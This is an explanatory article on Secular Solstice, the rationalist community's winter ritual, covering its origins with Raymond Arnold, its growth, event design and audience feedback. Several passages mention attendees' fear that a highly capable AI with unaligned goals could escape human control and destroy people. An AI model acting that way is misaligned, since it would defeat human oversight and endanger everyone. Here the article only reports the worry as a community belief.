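# Secular Solstice: a rationalist winter ritual about existential risk

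## What is Secular Solstice, and who celebrates it?

Secular Solstice, or just Solstice, is a non-religious winter gathering of songs and speeches, held on or near the longest night of the year. An evening usually begins bright and cheerful, turns sombre as the lights go out, reaches a point where everyone sits in the dark, and then moves back towards light. It tells the story of how people got from cold and hungry winters to the present, and considers what might still go very wrong or very right. Raymond Arnold, a web developer, held the first one for about twenty people in a New York apartment in December 2011. It has since become the largest annual event of the rationalist community, a movement with close ties to research on the dangers of AI. In *Solstice Season 2025* (2025), Arnold likens most of these evenings to a church service for people who need not all believe the same things but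 share a commitment to seeking truth and an excitement about human progress.

### The people in the room

The rationalist community formed in the mid-2000s around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher. Its members want to reason more accurately and to act on their conclusions, even when those sound strange. Many joined after reading Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning and AI, known as the Sequences, or his fan-fiction novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. The website LessWrong, once Yudkowsky's blog, is the community's main online forum, and much of the written history of Solstice consists of posts there. LessWrong readers also meet in person in many cities. Arnold had been going to the New York meetup for about a year when he held the first Solstice.

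Many rationalists worry about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of some permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. AI worries them most. They fear that a company will build a system far more capable than people, fail to give it goals that people would endorse, and lose control of it. They half-jokingly call a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe their p(doom). These estimates are subjective and vary a good deal, even among people who celebrate Solstice together. In December 2025 Arnold told the Berkeley audience that he didn't think humanity was going to make it. Anna Tchetchetkine, who works in policy at Google and has helped to produce the event since 2015, was less gloomy but found the prospect plausible, "which is scary".

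Tchetchetkine was talking to the religion reporter Hayden Royster, whose article *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists Grapple with AI Doomsday* is also the best outside account of who comes. The guest list that year included numerous AI researchers from the companies Google DeepMind and Anthropic and the nonprofits Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Redwood Research. AI safety, the work of keeping AI systems from doing catastrophic harm, grew in large part out of this community, so a safety researcher at Solstice is often just attending their own community's winter party. Royster gives no count, so it is hard to say whether such people made up a tenth of the room or half of it.

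Arnold was a Catholic who became a humanist. When he was growing up, his extended family sang for hours around a fire on Christmas Eve. He later found the Sequences. In his report on the first Solstice, which he posted to LessWrong as Raemon, he wrote that they had taught him how badly human thinking can go astray, and that anyone who builds a machine intelligence without first solving certain open problems could wreck the world. He now helps run LessWrong and Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley that serves as a conference and research centre. Lighthaven's parent company, Lightcone Infrastructure, describes the centre's mission as "ensuring that humanity survives this century". According to Royster, Arnold has earnestly called himself a sort of "village priest".

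### From twenty people to nearly five hundred

The second New York Solstice, on a weekend in mid-December 2012, drew about 50 people, some from Boston and San Francisco. For the third, Arnold asked LessWrong readers in *Winter Solstice 2013 Kickstarter* (2013) to help him fill an 800-seat auditorium. He hoped to rent the auditorium of the Society for Ethical Culture and to reach people who had never heard of LessWrong. One of his stated aims was to get them to take existential risk seriously. On Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money towards a project before it exists, a $25 pledge bought a ticket, and a $75 pledge also included a reception afterwards.

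The campaign met its funding goal. About 150 people attended, three times as many as the previous year but less than a fifth of the number he had hoped to seat.

By then other cities had started holding their own Solstices. An Ohio group held its own version in 2012, and rationalists in Melbourne did so in the middle of 2013, which is winter there. That December the San Francisco Bay Area held its first Solstice, for around 80 people, and smaller groups met in Boston, Vancouver and Leipzig. Arnold gives these figures in *Solstice 2014* (2014), his appeal for a second Kickstarter. He asked for $7,500 to pay for a venue, food, musicians, new recordings and a larger print run of a *Solstice Book of Traditions*, and wanted to raise enough beyond that to spend a couple of months helping other communities with their events. The campaign raised $8,157 from 164 backers.

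In the appeal, Arnold told readers to give only from what he called their "Warm Fuzzies" budget, the money they spend on feeling good. Many of them belonged to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and he did not want to compete with the charities they supported.

Arnold's *State of the Solstice 2014* (2014) reports attendance at that December's events. New York had 180 people, the Bay Area about 130, and Seattle between 50 and 60. San Diego had about 100 adults and 20 children at an event run by local secular groups with no connection to LessWrong. Arnold estimated around 20 people at the three-day gathering in Leipzig, but an attendee corrected this to 13 in the comments. Total attendance across the five events was roughly 500, about the same as in Berkeley alone in 2025.

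New York was still the larger of the two main events in 2014, but the Bay Area event soon overtook it. Its organisers planned for 300 people in a hall in central Berkeley in 2016 (*2016 Bay Area Winter Solstice*, 2016), and in early 2020 Arnold wrote a post about the shortage of seats. The pandemic then ruled out singing in crowded rooms, so organisers held Solstice online in December 2020. LessWrong's *Secular Solstice*, an index of writing about the event, lists notices for one session timed for the Americas and another for Europe.

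On 6 December 2025, nearly 500 people came to the Freight, a Berkeley music venue with 490 seats, to hear a live band and a choir of 28. They filled the theatre, so more might have come to a larger hall. The New York Solstice's growth is harder to track because Arnold still describes it as one of the largest but gives no recent head count.

Most people count the 2011 gathering in an apartment as the first Secular Solstice. The New York organisers, for instance, advertised their December 2018 ceremony as the "eighth annual" in *East Coast Rationalist Megameetup 2018* (2018), which makes 2011 the first. Other accounts call the 2013 event the first official Solstice, which is also reasonable. The gatherings of 2011 and 2012 were mainly for LessWrong readers, and in 2013 Arnold took the idea to the general public with a campaign for what he now called "A Secular Solstice". In September 2013 Arnold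 placed the first night almost three years earlier, and in October 2014 he placed it four years earlier. Both point to 2010, but he was probably counting winters. His original report confirms the 2011 date, since he posted it on 20 December 2011 and wrote that the celebration had taken place "last Friday", which was 16 December.

### Where people hold it now

Organisers announced at least eleven gatherings for December 2025, most of them in the comments under *Solstice Season 2025*.

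| Place | Date in 2025 | What the organisers planned |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | 6 December | Theatre ceremony, with a weekend of other events |
| Montreal | 13 December | Saturday evening celebration |
| Boyds, Maryland, for Baltimore and Washington | 14 December | Songs and speeches at a farmhouse, with a space for children |
| New York | 20 December | Ceremony at a hostel, with a weekend of other events |
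| Chicago | 20 December | Evening in a house |
| Seattle | 20 or 21 December (notices differ) | Ticketed ceremony at a hotel |
| Kent, near London | 21 December | Sunday of a weekend retreat |
| Austin, Texas | 21 December | Shared meal and singalong, without tickets |
| Kansas City | 21 December | Gathering at an arts venue and coffee house |
| Moscow | 21 December | Event at Monoid, an AI safety centre |
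| Boston | 27 December | Evening in nearby Somerville, without tickets |

The list is surely incomplete, because it depends on organisers posting their events, but it shows how widely the scale varies. Some events sold tickets, and others were potlucks. The connection to AI also appears far from California. The Moscow organisers chose as their theme the human values that a good AI should be aligned with, meaning that its goals should match them. The hosts in Kent used a house they call the Hogwarts School of Alignment and Rationality.

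Organisers in the southern hemisphere have to choose between holding Solstice in December and holding it in winter. One in New Zealand chose winter and held a first Solstice in June 2025, as a dinner party without the singing. It fell close to Matariki, the Māori new year, which made it a natural time for people to gather.

*Secular Solstice Roundup 2026* (Screwtape, 2026), a thread for announcing the coming winter's events, opened on 19 November. Within an hour, Screwtape, a pseudonymous LessWrong user, had posted the first two entries, which were New York, on 19 December at the same hostel as last year, and Boston, on 2 January 2027. Berkeley had no entry by then, but it was too early to tell whether it would hold a solstice.

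### Megameetups and smolstices

Two kinds of gathering have grown up around the public ceremonies, one larger and one smaller.

The larger is the "megameetup", a weekend for rationalists who travel from elsewhere, with the Solstice ceremony as its main evening. It is nearly as old as Solstice. *Winter Solstice Megameetup*, the notice for the second New York event, encouraged people from out of state to think about travel plans. By 2014 the weekend had a timetable. Visitors arrived from Friday onwards, and Arnold asked them to bring sleeping bags because there was floor space for everyone but not enough bedding. Saturday afternoon was an "unconference", where the attendees give the talks, and Solstice followed in the evening. Sunday had more talks, a session on planning New Year's resolutions strategically, and a discussion of how to create rituals for one's own community.

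The New York weekend took its present name, the East Coast Rationalist Megameetup, in 2017. Around a hundred people now spend it in one building, some of them sleeping in a room with eight bunk beds. *2023 East Coast Rationalist Megameetup* (2023) expected a couple of Californians and a European or two, as in most years.

Berkeley's counterpart takes place at Lighthaven. Tickets for the 2025 ceremony were sold on a sliding scale, with $35 suggested, according to *Berkeley Solstice Weekend*, and the megameetup cost another $50. Lighthaven also rented out rooms throughout December to people who wanted to stay longer. Tchetchetkine compares the period to a pilgrimage season, and had friends coming from Paris and Berlin. For someone who works on AI safety far from California, this may be the only weekend of the year when several hundred like-minded people are within a few streets.

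A "smolstice" (from "smol", an internet spelling of "small") is a Solstice at home for friends or family. Arnold suggests the night of 21 December, so that people who went to a big ceremony earlier in the month can still hold a small one. He describes one version in a living room and another around an outdoor fire, where the sunset replaces the dimming of the lights and some people take off their coats for a couple of minutes in the dark to feel the cold. The small version is arguably closer to his original idea, which was modelled on a family Christmas Eve with twenty-odd people squeezed around a dinner table. One LessWrong user has prepared a programme that hosts can print and use unchanged.

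### Who runs it

Local volunteers put on each Solstice event and choose its contents. No central body runs Solstice or approves the programmes. Screwtape notes that ceremonies vary by city and organiser, and that some change every year while others keep the same pattern.

Arnold urged groups to make the ritual their own as early as *Solstice/Ritual/Megameetups, 2013* (2013), where he held up Ohio's 2012 version as an example. It was completely different from New York's, centred on affirmations of friendship, and included a wedding. He advised several of the 2014 groups and collects announcements on LessWrong. The event's website, Secular Solstice, has optional guidance for organisers on which kinds of songs and stories tend to work.

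The Bay Area event is big enough to need a creative lead to shape each year's programme. Tchetchetkine did the job in 2023. Arnold had mostly left it to others for years before he took charge again in 2025, because he thought the speed of AI development made that year's Solstice urgent. The best evidence for the years in between is the public calls for volunteers, speakers and singers in LessWrong's index. Chelsea Voss posted the call for volunteers in 2019, a user named mingyuan in 2021, and the blogger Scott Alexander in 2022. Another user, tcheasdfjkl, asked for speeches and singers in 2023 and for song leaders in 2024. These calls suggest that the lead changes in most years but don't prove it, because the person who posts a call may not be the one who designs the evening. Sometimes a lead has to be recruited, as in March 2021, when there was a "job search" for someone to take on the Bay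 Area Solstice, a global one, or both.

The Bayesian Choir, named after the 18th-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, may be the most continuous institution. By 2014 it was meeting year-round at a member's house and singing other songs, some of them religious, for fun between Solstices. Arnold heard it that December, when he flew to California for the first Solstice he had not organised himself. He went straight from the airport to the dress rehearsal, where about thirty people were stringing up lights, decorating candles and squabbling over how to perform particular songs. The squabbling pleased him because it sounded to him like a family getting ready for a real holiday.

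## Why did its founder want a ritual about the future?

Arnold wanted another evening like his family's Christmas Eve, but with songs he could believe. He also wanted to feel something about existential risk, which he had so far only reasoned about. He explained this in a series of LessWrong posts.

### A Christmas Eve with different songs

Arnold's relatives began their Christmas Eve singing with Santa and Frosty and got more solemn until they reached "Silent Night". One year he brought a friend, who was amazed that anyone did this outside films. She told him afterwards that she'd had no idea Christmas could be so good. Posting as Raemon, he wrote that her reaction made him see how few people had an evening like this, and how ridiculous it was that he had only one a year.

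Arnold found Christmas carols powerful, but he didn't believe the words. His example was "Do You Hear What I Hear?", in which a shepherd boy tells a king about a newborn child and the king asks his people to take notice. Arnold loved the idea of a king stopping a nation for a poor baby. But the king does it because the baby is the son of God, and Arnold wanted the baby to matter because all babies do. He spent about a year looking for songs and stories that were as powerful as the carols and that his friends at the New York meetup thought were true.

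The event started out much sillier. In *Designing Ritual*, his account of planning the evening, Arnold admits that he had always wanted to throw a carolling party about Cthulhu, the monstrous god of H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. He added Stonehenge and the solstice only in the last few weeks, when he was working on the event for around 20 hours a week on top of his job. He thought the result wouldn't have been worth posting without them.

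He took most of the content from the Sequences, which everyone in the group knew, and the structure from familiar religious occasions. One was the Seder, the Jewish Passover meal. The New York group, most of whom were ethnically Jewish, had held a rationalist Seder that spring, and it gave him the idea of a Hanukkah in reverse, where people put out lights instead of lighting them. He also noticed that a Seder gets merrier as people drink. He wanted the opposite, so he kept dinner separate from the singing, and people who had been drinking were sober by the grim part.

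### The first night

The guests ate together and then sat in a circle. The evening's central story was about the first astronomers. Winter once killed people who hadn't spent the year preparing for it, and sometimes people who had. People thought the gods were angry and prayed for the sun to return. Over the ages, some of them noticed that the gods' anger followed a schedule. An invented answer about when the sun would return was no use to a family planning its harvest, so people had to watch the sky to find out.

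Arnold used Stonehenge to show how much its builders cared. By his figures, they moved 30 stones of at least 25 tons each over 25 miles and 80 stones of four tons each over 150 miles, and they aligned the monument with the solstices. He argued that his guests were warm and fed because millions of people like these had spent their lives preparing for the future.

Arnold called this a just-so story, "true enough for our purposes". One reader objected that hunger would have come around March, since December is soon after the harvest, and he made his opening line vaguer. The astronomy is open to doubt too, since a couple of posts and a clear horizon are enough to mark a solstice. The builders presumably dragged 25-ton stones about for ceremony as well as knowledge, which weakens the story but isn't a problem for someone trying to start a ritual.

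The evening was meant to begin with as many kinds of light as possible, from candles and oil lamps to lasers and lava lamps. The guests would put them out one at a time as the songs grew darker. When a single candle remained, someone would read a shortened version of Yudkowsky's essay "The Gift We Give to Tomorrow" and then put out the candle. "Brighter Than Today", which Arnold had written to carry people from the dark back towards the light, would follow, along with jubilant songs about a future in which humanity reaches the stars and is worthy of them.

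In practice, people forgot to turn the lights off. There weren't enough lights anyway, partly because Arnold had left his lava lamp at his parents' home. People also couldn't read lyrics in the dark, and he didn't know how to solve that. The gloom itself worked well. A few guests told him that the dark part had nearly made them cry, but that there weren't enough uplifting songs afterwards to end the evening.

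### Why Lovecraft, and why not for long

Lovecraft wrote horror and science fiction in the 1920s, and the alien gods in his stories are terrifying because they don't care about people. He said he based all his tales on the premise that human laws, interests and emotions have no significance in the universe at large. Arnold saw a dark version of his own community's beliefs in this. LessWrong readers thought that the range of possible minds was enormous and that very few would share human values. A powerful AI with different goals could destroy people without hating them. In *Solstice Evolutionary Paths*, Arnold (2017) recalled that the indifferent forces he had in mind in 2011 were evolution and a future "unfriendly" AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with human welfare.

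Some of the evening dealt with AI directly, but he thought it was hard to drop people straight into a profound mood. His family began Christmas with songs about Santa Claus, who has very little to do with the birth of Christ but puts everyone in the spirit of magic and generosity. He wanted Cthulhu to play the same role at Solstice, so the guests began with songs like "It's Beginning to Look a Lot Like Fish Men".

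Arnold disagreed with Lovecraft about how people should respond to the truth about their situation. Arnold wanted his guests to face it and get to work, whereas "The Call of Cthulhu" opens by calling ignorance a mercy and predicting that the truth will one day drive people mad or send them fleeing into a new dark age.

Arnold began cutting back the Lovecraft theme almost at once. He decided that he had put in too much of it because he liked it, and that the first five songs, which he had taken off the internet, weren't very good. One reader of the songbook told him that the Lovecraft passages seemed to be there because he had decided to use Lovecraft, and didn't convey any real sense of doom. But the larger reason was how the event looked to outsiders. He spent the next four years making the New York event more acceptable to the public, with no more of a "weird-cult" air than it needed, and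 he cut the cosmic horror early in that period.

By 2017 Arnold missed it, and proposed separate horror Solstices for 20 to 50 people. Laura Baur, a member of his mailing list, thought the mood was totally wrong for the season and suggested Halloween. Another member, Matthew Graves, raised a more serious concern, that a plush Cthulhu replaces the real danger with a symbol. People who sing jokes about a fictional monster may treat the whole subject as fiction, when the evening is meant to show them a danger in the real world. Arnold responded by suggesting that the night start with the silly songs and build to unrelieved horror by the middle.

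The theme lasted longer in Boston. Babcock's *Why Solstice?*, a speech for that city's celebration, reused Arnold's passages on Stonehenge and Lovecraft nearly word for word. Arnold's later summary in *Rational Ritual* (Raemon, 2017) does not mention monsters. It describes people who responded to darkness by making light and to disease by developing medicine, and whose work is not yet done.

### Knowing without feeling

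Arnold made his main case for ritual in a second post at the end of December 2011. His first and simplest reason was that singing and telling stories with friends is fun. The other was that studying rationality had made him better at working out which causes deserved his effort, but hadn't made him care about them accordingly. He still felt more for one smiling orphan he could hand a Christmas present than for a million starving strangers.

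People in the distant future were even harder to care about, because most of us care less about things the later they happen, which economists call time discounting. Existential risk adds another difficulty, because the best available plan might not work. Arnold might die before anyone found out, and so never have the satisfaction of knowing he had helped anybody.

He already accepted the arguments, so another one wouldn't have solved this. He thought very few people can run a community or find the will to act on logic alone. LessWrong was an example, because many readers had come to the Sequences for the parables and the emotional story as well as the reasoning. Ritual also appeals to emotion, so he built the evening as a narrative that joined past, present and future.

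He didn't explain how the narrative was supposed to change anyone's feelings, but the Stonehenge story suggests an answer. A listener first hears about strangers who prepared for a future that turned out to include the listener. Sitting in a warm room, the listener can easily feel grateful to them. Then the story moves forward, and the listener takes the strangers' place, working for people who haven't been born. Those people are as numerous and distant as before, but they are now part of a story that the listener already belongs to.

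Arnold hoped for a culture that helps people bring their emotions into line with the expected value of their actions. Expected value is the size of a benefit multiplied by the chance of getting it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million people has the same expected value as saving a thousand people for certain, although hardly anyone would find the two equally moving. Bringing emotions into line with expected value only helps if the estimates are sound. Feelings that match a mistaken estimate make the mistake harder to give up, and Arnold counted this among the dangers of ritual.

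### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Arnold called the trouble with large numbers scope insensitivity, the tendency for people's concern to grow very little as the number of lives at stake grows. LessWrong readers knew the term from Yudkowsky's essay *Scope Insensitivity*, which opens with a survey that asked three groups how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The average answer was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Yudkowsky argued that people picture one exhausted bird with oil on its feathers and put a price on their reaction to that picture.

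*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports the survey. In May and June 1991, the researchers gave questionnaires to 1,205 shoppers at two malls in Georgia. They described a plan to put wire nets over waste-oil ponds in the south-western United States and asked how much each shopper's household would pay for it. The three versions of the questionnaire differed only in the number of bird deaths the nets would prevent each year. The researchers excluded about 29% of the answers, such as protests and implausibly large sums. The median of the remaining answers was $25 in all three groups, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The average answer worked out to four cents per bird in the version with the fewest deaths and less than a twentieth of a cent in the version with the most.

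This result needs some caution because nobody paid anything and each shopper saw only one of the three numbers, so no one compared 2,000 birds with 200,000 and judged them about equal. Exxon, which sponsored the study, also had a stake in the result. After the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill of 1989, the company expected the government to use such surveys to put a price on the damage, and it hired the team to examine the method. Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, later wrote that Exxon had no influence on what they studied or how, but a finding that the surveys were unreliable was still useful to the company.

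The finding has held up only in a weaker form. Critics claimed that hardly anyone except Exxon's researchers and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had tested the effect on separate groups. The economist Richard Carson answered in *Contingent Valuation Surveys* with more than 30 such tests. In *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, Lopes and Kipperberg (2020) note that many later surveys find people willing to pay more for more. They collected 13 explanations for the surveys that don't, from vague questions to small samples. One is that people are paying for the feeling of having done good, and will pay about the same for it whatever the number. Another is that the first few thousand birds may be worth more to people than the next few thousand.

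Lopes and Kipperberg also analysed a Norwegian survey about preventing oil spills of four sizes. People offered to pay 1,086 kroner on average to prevent a small spill and 1,869 to prevent a very large one, the only pair of sizes with a clear statistical difference. So people do offer more to prevent greater harm, but usually much less than in proportion to the harm, which is enough to support Arnold's argument. The argument may even be stronger for people than for birds, because someone can reasonably say that a species is safe once enough birds survive, but it is much harder to say that the last thousand human lives matter less than the first.

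UK Fundraising's *Brain study reveals what limits our compassion for large-scale and overseas crises* describes a more direct test of feelings than a survey about money. British volunteers lay in a scanner and read 200 headlines about real events that had endangered anywhere from one person to tens of thousands. Their brain activity rose with the amount of their own prize money at risk, but broadly fell as the number of other people whose lives were at risk went up. This is close to what Arnold described, although brain activity is a rough guide to how much anyone cares.

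The evidence for his example of the smiling orphan is weaker. Psychologists long believed that people give more to a single identified victim than to a statistic, and a well-known 2007 experiment supported this. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat that experiment, by Maier and colleagues in 2024, which found no effect. This doesn't refute Arnold, because he was imagining a child he would meet, not one he would read about. But his example now rests more on common experience than on laboratory evidence.

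### What the work did for Arnold

Arnold reported that putting the Solstice's story together had helped him "to finally give Existential Risk the weight it deserves". It took several weeks of intense effort before a few ideas came together in a metaphor he could use to change how he felt. But after three weeks of reading about the cruelty of the universe, he could hardly tell any more which passages were moving, and as a result he cut too much from Yudkowsky's essay.

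The change in feeling had not yet led to any particular action. He had not committed to helping the Singularity Institute, the AI risk nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. But he said that if he got better information about how effective it was, he would now be emotionally able to act on it.

While planning the first Solstice, Arnold several times had the profound feeling he was seeking. He didn't have it on the night, when he felt like a performer and a bit like a scientist watching an experiment. Most of the guests he spoke to had been touched by at least one moment, and everyone seemed keen to do it again. Still, he didn't think one evening had given them what weeks of preparation had given him, and he didn't know whether anyone could get the same result with less work.

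## How is an evening put together?

Organisers call the passage from light into darkness and back "the arc". Arnold explained it to new organisers in a tutorial, *Running a Secular Solstice*, on the Secular Solstice website. His version lasts about two hours, and roughly three-quarters of it is music. He thinks the arc matters more than the singing, and is happy for groups that prefer stories to tell more of them.

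The most detailed practical guide is *How I Run Solstice, Step by Step* by Maia Werbos (2023), who spent about six years in the Bayesian Choir and has run small Solstices in Washington and the Bay Area. Werbos aims for 75 minutes but usually ends up nearer 90, with around 20 songs, speeches and other items. Werbos finds some of Arnold's practical advice dated but mostly keeps his arc.

### From the door to the dark

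Doors usually open at least half an hour before the start so that people can talk. Werbos likes an early icebreaker to get strangers speaking to each other. In *Solstice, Then And Now*, one of Werbos's opening speeches, the speaker asks first-time attendees to raise their hands and welcomes them. Arnold favours food and alcohol at this point, but wants nobody to have more than a couple of drinks, and the bar closes when the mood changes.

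The first three to five songs are cheerful and easy. Arnold cares more about whether people can sing them than whether they fit the theme. Short anecdotes between the songs introduce the hardship of winter, the first astronomers and the rise of civilisation, and make people feel part of a tradition rather than a concert audience. Jokes help too. Jeff Kaufman, a musician who helps run the Boston event and posts as jefftk, opened with a comic song about existential risk to a tune that everyone knew. *Boston Solstice 2019 Retrospective* (jefftk, 2019) quotes a guest who, if asked the day before, would have said they wouldn't enjoy such a thing.

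Then the organisers put out a third of the lights. The next few songs are about death and injustice, but also about progress in science and philosophy. The organisers put out another third of the lights, and someone gives a speech that makes the mood much darker. Arnold keeps the sombre songs after it to under 12 minutes in total, because an audience can't stay in that state for long.

Now almost everything goes dark, including the projector that shows the lyrics. In Arnold's outline on Secular Solstice, two singers with candles lead one last quiet song and blow them out. The song's message is that people still have each other, even if there is no God to help them. A speaker then tells a story by the light of a single candle, often about a hardship of their own, and finds some reason to keep going. In 2020, Werbos filled this slot with a doctor's account of an Italian town overwhelmed by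 COVID. The speaker blows out the candle, and everyone sits through the moment of darkness, which lasts a minute.

"Brighter Than Today" usually comes next, and people relight the candles as they sing. The songs after it are about the modern world and what people have built together, and a last story is about the far future. The early songs of the evening should hint that things are not okay, while the songs in this bright section should sound as if sung by people who have been through something and come out more confident. Werbos likes to finish with songs that nearly everyone knows, such as "Lean on Me".

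How dark an evening feels is hard to judge from the stage. *The Three Winter Solstices of 2023*, by a Denver organiser who went to the Washington, New York and Bay Area events on consecutive weekends, describes the Bay Area event as much brighter than the year before. Its programme had extra sections before dusk and after dawn. Tchetchetkine, the creative lead, replied that it was meant to be dark and included the most depressing song Tchetchetkine knew. Many people had asked why it wasn't dark, though at least one person had never recovered from the gloom.

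### Getting people to sing

Most adults rarely sing in a group, and Arnold thinks embarrassment stops them more than lack of skill. In *Clumping Solstice Singalongs in Groups of 2-4* (2020), he recommends at least 16 singalongs, mostly in runs of two to four. Many people need two songs in a row before they will consider joining in, and a long speech makes them shy again. So he keeps introductions within each run to 10–30 seconds and puts speeches between runs. After about eight songs, in his experience, people start to feel more connected to each other and to what they are singing about.

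He also uses the early songs as lessons. People learn to be loud in the first and energetic in the second. The third has a simple, repetitive tune that they can pick up as they go. The fourth has a harder tune, so they hear each line before repeating it. By the middle of the evening a newcomer should be able to cope with the moderately difficult "Brighter Than Today". An audience that can manage one complicated song can't manage thirty, so at the first Solstice Arnold allowed himself two or three hard songs and about as many medium ones. He made the rest easy, which also made them less interesting.

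Even a song written for the Solstice can have problems. Alex Federici wrote a chant about the sun to open the 2013 New York event, and Secular Solstice's *Bring the Light* lists two mistakes in it. The audience had no time to breathe before one line. They also had to answer every line with the same three words, and remembering to do so made them miss what the song was about. The organisers decided to add a pause and have people repeat each line instead.

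Arnold (2025), in *One Shot Singalonging is an attitude, not a skill or a song-difficulty-level*, argues that an audience will join in on an unfamiliar song when enough people take it for granted that singing badly is fine. Arnold's favourite evidence is from the second New York Solstice, held in a living room. A professional musician had planned to coax the audience into a song that only he and Arnold knew, but 50 people joined in at full volume within seconds. Kaufman, who was there, replied that the singing was a big part of why he and his wife had travelled from Boston, so the crowd was probably keener than most. Arnold accepted this for the visitors but not for the New Yorkers, who were about half the room.

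A large theatre makes this much harder. People sit further apart, can't hear the confident singers, and feel that there is a performance to spoil. For Berkeley in 2025, Arnold planned to replace the chairs in about a fifth of the hall with blankets and floor seats, so that at least part of the audience would sit close together. A reader suggested placing strong singers around the room. Kaufman had done this in his house in 2019 and liked it, but Arnold thought it too hard to organise among 500 people who want to sit with their friends.

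Years of practice may affect how many people sing along as much as the room does. New York had sung about 20 songs a year for a decade, and Arnold's impression in 2020 was that far more of its audience joined in than in the Bay Area, where organisers had often scheduled only six to nine singalongs, spaced far apart. Nobody has counted how many people sing, and some of the songs are hard. One person at the 2019 Bay Area event heard people stumbling over the rhythm of "Brighter Than Today", which Arnold had already revised three or four times to make it easier. Boston still sings the 2013 version because Kaufman finds the simpler one repetitive.

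### Controlling the light

After the first Solstice, Arnold worked out that each light should be one of the brightest still lit when it goes out, because nobody notices a candle going out in a bright room. The electric lights therefore go first and a single candle goes last. Because people can't read lyrics in the dark, organisers now use very familiar songs for the darkest part, or songs in which the audience repeats each line after a leader. Werbos prefers the repeated-line songs because people put down their lyric sheets and look at the singer.

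Candles cause more trouble than one would expect. Some burn out halfway through the evening, and others are no good for lighting the next candle. Arnold had spent about $250 testing them by the time he wrote *On Not Screwing Up Ritual Candles* (2020), in which he tries to persuade other hosts to spend $50. In Boston in 2018, the candles were small and hard to light, and everyone had to wait until they were lit before "Brighter Than Today" could start. For 2019, Kaufman bought ten-inch tapers and had people light them during the song.

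He still wasn't satisfied with the 2022 arrangement. The candles stayed unlit until that song, and the electric lights came up during it, so the guests spent hardly any time in candlelight. *Boston Solstice 2022 Retrospective* (jefftk, 2022) gives his plan to begin the second half by candlelight next time, put the candles out as the songs got darker, and relight them at the same point as before.

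Werbos likes to let the sunset darken the event, and starts at about 4 p.m. when it is outdoors or in a room with plenty of windows. One outdoor plan was to lead everyone after the moment of darkness to a spot where they could see the city lights, and sing "Brighter Than Today" there. This didn't quite have the intended effect, and there was "one casualty". Werbos still thinks the idea could work, but warns people to watch for tree branches.

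### Choosing the speeches

*Bay Solstice 2019 Retrospective* (mingyuan, 2020) gives the fullest account of how organisers choose speeches. Mingyuan was the creative lead that year and worked with Chelsea Voss and Nat Kozak for almost twelve months. She decided what message each point in the arc needed, found a text that fitted, and only then looked for a speaker. Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, read an old post from his blog after she and Voss had shortened it and he had revised their version. Another speaker reworked a speech by Arnold that relied on New York's cold and made less sense in Berkeley.

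Arnold thinks readings from the Sequences tend to work badly unless heavily edited, because Yudkowsky didn't write them as speeches. Personal stories are more powerful, but few people have both a suitable experience and the time and skill to write about it. When several speakers write independently, they tend to cover the same ground, and the mood rises and falls when it should be steadily darkening.

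Mingyuan also acted as host and explained why each piece was there, because audiences at the Solstices she had been to mostly had to work out the arc for themselves. Scott Alexander went further in 2022 and wrote a linking speech for almost every gap in the programme. Werbos thought this worked very well.

### What the 2019 audience thought

The 2019 programme had 28 pieces, and mingyuan tested it repeatedly. The first run-through, in June, was three people on her bedroom floor singing along to recordings. She was still cutting pieces after the dress rehearsal, a week before the event. About 50 people filled in the feedback form afterwards and rated each piece on a five-point scale from "hated" to "love". Some of the results are below, with the two lowest ratings combined into one figure and the two highest into another.

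| Piece | Hated or disliked | Meh | Liked or loved |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Eulogy" (personal speech) | 0 | 1 | 41 |
| "Singularity" (song) | 3 | 0 | 40 |
| "Pale Blue Dot" (reading) | 0 | 3 | 37 |
| "Brighter Than Today" (song) | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Moment of darkness | 2 | 5 | 32 |
| "Five Thousand Years" (closing song) | 6 | 7 | 27 |
| "Bitter Wind Lullaby" (song) | 3 | 11 | 26 |
| "Endless Lights" (song) | 3 | 11 | 23 |
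| Yudkowsky's talk after the end | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| "Son of Man" (song) | 9 | 10 | 21 |

The success of "Eulogy" fits Arnold's view of personal stories. Scores also depend on performance as well as material. "Bitter Wind Lullaby" and "Endless Lights" are usually popular, and mingyuan blames their lukewarm scores on musicians who couldn't agree on the time signature. She had auditioned the speakers and lead singers but not the instrumentalists, which she called an obvious mistake.

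The moment of darkness scored better than her description of "mixed reviews" suggests. It lasted two minutes, and she had asked people to look up at the stars a planetarium was projecting overhead and think of someone they had lost. Many said it hadn't worked for them because nobody close to them had died. The same words had gone well at a small Solstice in Madison. She would now let people sit with whatever they were feeling.

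The ending was also weak, and Mingyuan had to go on stage to tell people it was over. She cites the peak-end rule, the psychological finding that people judge an experience largely by its most intense moment and its end, and says she might have stopped at "Singularity", the previous song. Arnold agreed that the song would probably have made a better finish, but was uneasy about a rationalist event always ending on a song whose picture of the future was described in that year's introduction as "oddly specific and probably false".

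### Warning people, and looking after them

The worst mistake in 2019 came after the closing song, when Yudkowsky gave a light-hearted talk that touched on weight loss, which can be a painful subject for people with eating disorders. Mingyuan had moved the talk to the end so that people could skip it, but nobody had time to leave, and it hurt some people badly. She apologised and recommended giving spoken warnings as well as printed ones, allowing a longer pause, and asking a few people in the audience to get up first so that leaving feels normal.

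The evening itself upset other people by reminding them that they were lonely or could be achieving more. Mingyuan didn't want to change that, because she saw facing a vast, cold universe as pretty much the point of Solstice. She suggested telling people more clearly what to expect. For example, the notice for *Boston Secular Solstice 2025* (2025) tells newcomers to expect alternating speeches and songs, social pressure to sing, and talk of death.

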